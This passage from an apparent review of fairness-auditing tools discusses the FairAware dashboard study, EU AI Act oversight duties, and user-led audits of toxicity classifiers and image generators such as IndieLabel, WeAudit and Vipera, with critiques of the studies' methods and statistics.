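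The 42 correct answers didn't require much understanding either, because participants only had to read the screen correctly. FairAware displays a score for every group, so a participant who chose age could search for it and copy down the age group with the lowest score. The researchers had to check each participant's weights to mark the answers, since changing the weights could change which group scored lowest.

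Some group will come last on any attribute, even if the algorithm treats everyone fairly. Participants did not have to judge whether the gap was large enough to matter or could be due to chance. Verheyden and colleagues could have tested this judgment, because they knew which attributes they had left unbiased.

Neither how well participants thought they understood nor how well they actually understood predicted who would succeed. Verheyden and colleagues call time on task the only significant predictor, although the successful participants were also younger. The researchers suggest several short sessions instead of one long one, which is sensible for a tool that takes time to learn. But the study did not assign people different amounts of time, so careful people may have worked more slowly and also made fewer mistakes.

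The third task was closer to a real investigation, and the dashboard helped less with it. Only ten participants used the causal page, which the researchers had built for this purpose. Seven people called that page the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for the task. The researchers do not report how many participants identified a plausible cause.

### Felt and actual understanding

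The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, a small but statistically significant improvement. Answering the same questions twice may account for some of it, and the study had no comparison group that took the test twice without using the dashboard. The increase also excludes anything people learned from the tutorial, which came before the first test.

Job seekers improved significantly and HR employees did not, but this is weak evidence that job seekers learned more, because the difference between the two groups' gains was not significant. The groups did not differ significantly in felt understanding or mental workload either. In written comments, though, 16 job seekers and only two HR employees said they felt overwhelmed. (The published total is 22, which does not match these figures.)

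Felt understanding was a poor guide to the test score. The correlation between them was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 70 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.47. Other correlations suggest where the feeling of understanding came from:

| | Felt understanding | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
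| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mental workload | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people felt they understood the tool when it looked familiar, and warn that the most confident users may be the supposed experts. However, the researchers measured "familiarity" by asking participants how comfortable they were with metrics, statistics and graphs. Generally confident people would rate both their comfort and their understanding highly, so general confidence may explain part of the pattern.

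Earlier evidence also suggests that confidence is an unreliable sign of understanding. In Saha and colleagues' first study, which covered only equal selection rates, people who felt more confident scored higher (correlation 0.39). In the second study, which added three more complicated rules, there was no such relationship.

### What the test measured

The low scores do not show that participants misunderstood the four metrics. By the researchers' count, 72% of the points involved FairAware's overall score, and only 16% came from questions explicitly about what a metric means. A participant could fully understand the impact ratio and still lose most of the points for not knowing how the dashboard combines it with the other metrics.

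The form of a question also made a large difference. After the tasks, 43 participants picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. On the next question, 16 of them received no marks for explaining the ratio in their own words, even though they could still see the list. Some had probably guessed the first answer. Others may have understood the ratio but not wanted to write an explanation during a long, tiring session, whose mental demand participants rated at 6.2 out of 7 on average.

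Verheyden and colleagues wrote their own test because no validated one existed for this kind of tool. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the written answers and agreed reasonably well, but this does not show that the questions measure a single ability. Saha and colleagues had this problem when they extended their nine questions from one fairness rule to four. Answers to different questions were no longer consistent with each other, and for one rule they had to discard five of the nine. If FairAware's test has a similar weakness, its scores would be noisy, making their correlation with participants' sense of their own understanding look weaker than it is.

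### Building checks into the tool

Verheyden and colleagues recommend putting short comprehension checks into fairness tools. For example, a tool could show a pop-up question about whether a group's overall score would go up, go down or stay the same if its balance worsened, and briefly explain the answer to users who get it wrong. The study's findings support checking people's knowledge instead of relying on their confidence, but the researchers did not test whether such pop-ups would improve anyone's understanding or decisions.

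The checks would also need a reliable answer key. As Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio, it cannot exceed 1, and values closer to 1 mean more equal treatment. Yet their example of a mistaken belief is that a high ratio indicates fairness, and they say it indicates unfairness. A check based on this example would tell people who understood the metric that they were wrong.

Verheyden and colleagues make a more controversial proposal for groups that negotiate a shared fairness policy, as the EARN teams did. They worry that confident people with mistaken ideas could mislead the others, so they suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass a comprehension check.

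The people with the most at stake could lose influence as a result. In Saha and colleagues' second study, people with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, after accounting for which rule they had learned. If a panel had ten members from each group, with average scores of 60% and 46%, and weighted each vote in proportion to the member's score, the graduates would have 57% of the votes. A pass mark could have a much larger effect. At least half of FairAware's participants would have failed a test with a pass mark of 50%. If understanding was as unrelated to success as the study suggests, many of those who failed would have been people who had named the right group.

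Political philosophers debate the same problem in *epistocracy*, a system that gives better-informed citizens more political power. Critics object that it would favour already advantaged groups. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* replies that unequal representation is not inherently unfair and that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection. Even if that is right, a test for a fairness panel would have to cover the relevant knowledge. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participatory projects need local knowledge from people's lived experience as well as technical expertise. A job seeker may know why carers have gaps in their employment without knowing how FairAware calculates consistency.

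Weighting opinions by comprehension could also make a panel more critical. Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a fairness rule better tended to like it slightly less. They feared that problems would go uncorrected if the people least able to recognise them were also the least likely to protest. That is a good reason to explain the metrics better, and a comprehension check can identify who needs an explanation without giving anyone's vote less weight. Some objections do not depend on the metrics. For example, a participant can object to counting employment gaps against job seekers without understanding impact ratios.

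### What the EU AI Act requires

Verheyden and colleagues relate their findings to the EU AI Act, which they describe as now requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. They argue that a confident user who has quickly read the dashboard but not grasped the metrics does not provide "meaningful human oversight". That phrase is not in the article that sets out the duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

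- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it.

Organisations that use such systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A comprehension check could help an employer show that its staff are competent, but neither duty mentions one or requires employers to consult job seekers about fairness.

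These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. Systems used in employment had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

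A vacancy recommender like the one in the study could well be classified as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines put targeted job advertising in that category if it uses profiling to decide who sees which vacancies.

### From seeing a bias to making fairer decisions

Oversight also depends on what people do with their knowledge. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were equally likely to follow the advice whether or not the system had been programmed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, a problem that a comprehension check would not solve.

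Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether a chart of an AI system's ethnic bias would help. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole in invented cases based on the COMPAS data, first without the chart or with it, in varying order. The recommendations and the biases in the charts were simulated. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of black and white candidates who were denied parole:

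| | Decisions per person | Average gap by race | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 19 points | 20 points |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14 points | 14 points |

The last column shows the average gap for someone who ignored race and decided every case by tossing a coin. That gap shrinks because percentages based on more decisions vary less by chance. The drop almost exactly matches the improvement over unaided judgement that Daish and colleagues attribute to the chart, even though they simulated their design beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions not significant. A fair comparison would give every participant the same number of decisions with and without the chart.

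## IndieLabel and WeAudit: audits by the users of a system

FairAware and most of the tools before it work from a table in which each row is a person, with a decision, some protected attributes and often a true outcome. Many everyday systems produce no such table. Moderation software that scores website comments and image generators that turn a written *prompt* into pictures do not come with a column for sex or a record of the right answer. IndieLabel and WeAudit let ordinary users audit such systems by supplying the missing judgements.

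### Why the usual data are missing

Whether a comment is toxic depends on the reader, so a toxicity rating can't be checked against a later outcome the way a lender's prediction can be checked against repayment. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people to rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

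Kumar and colleagues compared the ratings with those of Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Even when Perspective gave a comment at least 0.9 out of 1, participants disagreed with its assessment in half the cases. If an auditor averaged everyone's ratings and treated the result as the truth, the error rate would only measure how far the software departs from the average opinion.

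Protected attributes are just as hard to obtain. Commenters rarely state their race, and a comment may harm someone other than its author. The people in generated images do not exist, so an auditor can record only how they look. There is also no correct picture of "a doctor", and an auditor could try an unlimited number of prompts.

Some harms are hard to count. In a study by Mack and colleagues, 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated images and found that the images tended to show disabled people as wheelchair users who were sad, lonely and incapable. An auditor who only counted how often disabled people appeared would have missed this demeaning stereotype, and Fairlearn does not measure stereotypes of this kind.

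### IndieLabel: predicting one person's ratings

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, argue that expert audits can find only the problems that experts think to test for. Their web tool, IndieLabel, lets people without technical training audit Perspective. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.
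2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model to predict how this user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user chooses a topic from a menu or defines one with keywords. A histogram shows where Perspective agrees with the predicted ratings and where it does not.
4. The user reads the comments behind the histogram, selects examples and explains in a report what Perspective gets wrong.

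An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Without the second step, the user would have to rate thousands of comments by hand.

The prediction relies on *collaborative filtering*, the technique that online shops use to recommend products. It needs data that record each rater's answers separately, because an average would hide who disagreed with whom. A common version calculates

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ × qᵢ

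Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how strict user u is in general, and bᵢ is how toxic people in general find comment i. The last term captures taste. The software learns pᵤ and qᵢ from the ratings, usually with several such pairs for each user and comment, and doesn't name what they stand for. Suppose that qᵢ happens to be high for comments with offensive words and low for comments that are insulting without them, and that a certain user cares more about meaning than about words, so her pᵤ is −1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model might predict:

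| | Reclaimed slur, used in a friendly way | Insult without offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings (μ) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| User's strictness (bᵤ) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Comment's general toxicity (bᵢ) | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Taste (pᵤ × qᵢ) | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | −1 × −1.2 = +1.2 |
| Predicted rating | 0.7 | 2.1 |

If Perspective flags the first comment and passes the second, IndieLabel will list both as likely disagreements, although the user has rated neither.

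Some of the listed disagreements will be mistakes by the prediction model. Suppose the model gets the user's verdict wrong for 15% of comments, and she actually disagrees with Perspective on 100 out of 1,000. The tool would list 85 of these, along with 135 comments on which they agree. If she disagreed on half of the comments, it would list 425 real disagreements and 75 false ones. She can rule out the false ones by reading them, but the heights of the bars remain estimates, and the tool won't show her the disagreements that the model missed.

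The prediction is probably least accurate for the people whose views an audit most needs. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from those of raters with similar tastes, and the data may include few such raters for a member of a small community. If none of the 20 comments she rates contains a reclaimed slur, the model has to infer her opinion of one from her ratings of comments on other subjects. She can improve the prediction by rating more comments. The published code for Lam and colleagues' *IndieLabel* prompts users to rate at least 40 before it trains a model.

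### What 17 participants found

Lam and colleagues tested IndieLabel with 17 people who had no technical background. Participants audited set topics in some tasks and chose their own in others. They independently found problems that formal audits had already identified. Earlier research had found, for instance, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mention race or gender and to phrases associated with African American English.

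They also raised problems that earlier audits had under-reported. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma. It also flagged too many comments that contained slurs reclaimed by marginalised communities or discussed sensitive subjects such as sexual assault. This over-flagging can silence the people moderation is supposed to protect.

The match with formal audits suggests that the method picks up real faults as well as personal irritation. The new findings have no such benchmark, so they are still hypotheses, though well illustrated. Someone would still have to collect ratings from many members of the affected communities to learn how often they think Perspective makes each error.

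The participants disagreed on some topics. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer used it as an insult, while others did not want it in their community at all. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers need to know about such differences so that they can decide explicitly whose view the system should follow. If developers averaged the reports, they would make that decision without anyone noticing.

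### WeAudit: paired prompts and shared reports

IndieLabel needs a stock of comments that other people have already rated. An image generator offers nothing comparable, because each prompt produces new pictures. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, instead have users compare the generator's outputs with one another, in three stages:

- *Investigate*: the user enters two related prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a nurse", and looks at the two sets of images side by side.
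- *Deliberate*: users discuss what they have found with others, who may notice something else or see no harm in it.
- *Report*: the user describes the problem for the system's developers.

The second prompt takes the place of a true outcome. One picture of a male doctor is unremarkable, but a row of male doctors next to a row of female nurses suggests a stereotype. The comparison resembles editing an applicant's record in the What-If Tool, but a loan model normally gives the same record the same score, while an image generator starts from random noise and produces different pictures each time. Two sets of images can therefore differ by chance.

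Suppose an image generator depicts 40% of doctors as women. About 13% of four-image sets would contain only men (0.6⁴). Someone who tried 50 occupations with that same share of women would see about six all-male sets and might report each as bias. With 15 images per prompt, only about one set in 2,100 would be all male.

For three weeks, 45 people used WeAudit to examine Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. WeAudit's discussion stage gives developers some assurance that a complaint is more than one person's impression. However, participants who look only at the pictures in the complaint can confirm that those are offensive, but not that the generator often produces similar ones.

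Deng and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners who work on generative AI in industry. They conclude that WeAudit helped users notice harms, reflect on them and describe them in a form that practitioners could act on. This matters because companies have trouble turning complaints into fixes. But the interviews recorded practitioners' opinions of the reports, and the researchers did not track whether any report led to a change in a model. The study also does not show how many of the same problems participants would have found by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion on their own.

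### Vipera: from a striking example to a count

*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) is a later interface that counts what appears in larger sets of images. The researchers first consulted five experienced auditors, who mostly worked by "just looking at the images", usually about ten at a time.

In Vipera, the user enters a prompt and chooses how many images to generate. An AI model examines up to four of them and draws a *scene graph*, a tree that divides the scene into foreground and background and lists objects such as a doctor or medical equipment. The user can then attach a question to any object, such as the doctor's gender, with "male" and "female" as the permitted answers. A second AI model labels every image, and a bar chart in the tree shows the totals. Pointing at a bar highlights the images it counts, so the user can check and correct their labels.

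Vipera also suggests what to examine next. It may show two images that differ in some detail and suggest counting that detail, or it may suggest replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the prompt. If the user accepts the new prompt, Vipera applies the existing questions to the images of nurses, and the bar charts compare the two professions.

A count is better evidence than a striking pair of pictures, but it is still uncertain. If none of 15 doctors is a woman, the generator's true share of women could still be as high as 18%, by the usual 95% standard. With none in 100 images, the limit falls to 3%. Labelling errors can also distort the count. One of the five auditors said that the AI labelling tools he used were right only about 90% of the time. If a generator made 20% of doctors and 90% of nurses women, labels with that accuracy would put the shares at 26% and 82%, shrinking the gap from 70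 to 56 percentage points. Either gap would describe only those two prompts, not the generator's overall error rate, and the auditor probably chose them because they looked suspicious.

Huang and colleagues tested Vipera with 20 students and four expert auditors, all in their twenties. Everyone started with a version that had neither the scene graph nor the suggestions. Half then used a version with only the scene graph, the other half used one with only the suggestions, and everyone finished with the full system. They had 15 minutes with each version to learn as much as they could about Stable Diffusion XL.

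With guidance, participants explored more prompts, images and questions than without it. Combining the two kinds of guidance also reduced their workload on average. Because the versions share the same basic functions, this is a better comparison than one with an unrelated tool. However, participants always used the full system last, after half an hour of practice, and they could reuse the same prompts. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the full version might judge the simpler ones by what was missing. That is a reasonable concern about the ratings, but practice could also explain the wider exploration. Participants who explore more also don't necessarily find more serious problems.

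*Seeing Twice* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lets users compare images from up to four generators side by side, which can reveal whether only one of them produces a stereotype. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that propose prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent combines the findings from many audits in a dashboard for practitioners.

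### Whose experience the reports contain

Personal experience helps people recognise harms that experts overlook, but a small group may lack the relevant experience. If only members of a community that makes up 5% of users can see a problem, a random group of 17 users has a 42% chance of including none of them, and a group of 45 has a 10% chance. When an audit finds no problem for a community, the reason may be that none of its members took part.

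Recruiting one member of a community is not enough either, because that person may sincerely find a word harmless when other members do not. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that people from marginalised communities disagree among themselves about reclaimed slurs, and that Perspective's scores match their judgements poorly. Their judgements depended partly on whether the writer used the word as an insult and whether the writer was referring to themselves.

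To learn how common a view is, a developer has to survey a representative sample, as Kumar and colleagues tried to do. But their survey could not have revealed a problem that nobody had thought to include, so it makes sense to use audits to find problems and surveys to measure them. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools with educators in Hawaiʻi, notes that companies often recruit user auditors through crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the best results. It adds that few researchers have designed auditing tools for particular communities.

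### Whether developers act

User-led audits have changed some systems without any special tool. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues point out that Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before release and found none. In 2021 the company offered rewards to outsiders who found further biases in it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that other user-led audits led large companies to change or withdraw algorithms, or prompted lawmakers to propose new policies.

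These are the known successes, and many other complaints probably had no effect. Thousands of Twitter users could also repeat the test in public and embarrass the company, an advantage that a single IndieLabel user lacks. Lam told Stanford HAI that reports would work best if they went directly to developers before a system's launch. An outside group can audit a system without the company's consent, but then it depends on public pressure.

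Companies have also set up some ways for people to find and report problems with models. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) mentions Meta's use of Dynabench, a platform where people try to make language models fail, and buttons for reporting harmful outputs at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Only the company sees the complaints sent through such a button, and it decides which ones deserve a response. The WeAudit paper raises the same imbalance of power, in which users contribute their time and sometimes painful experiences while the company keeps control of the model.

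A public record gives users a little more leverage. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit group, put IndieLabel online and let users send their reports to its AI Vulnerability Database, where people outside the company can find them. But IndieLabel audits Perspective, a service that Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what the closure means for research that relied on Perspective for measurement. Websites that still want automatic moderation will have to switch to other software. Anyone who wants to audit that software with IndieLabel's method will first need its scores and a set of comments with each rater's answers recorded separately.
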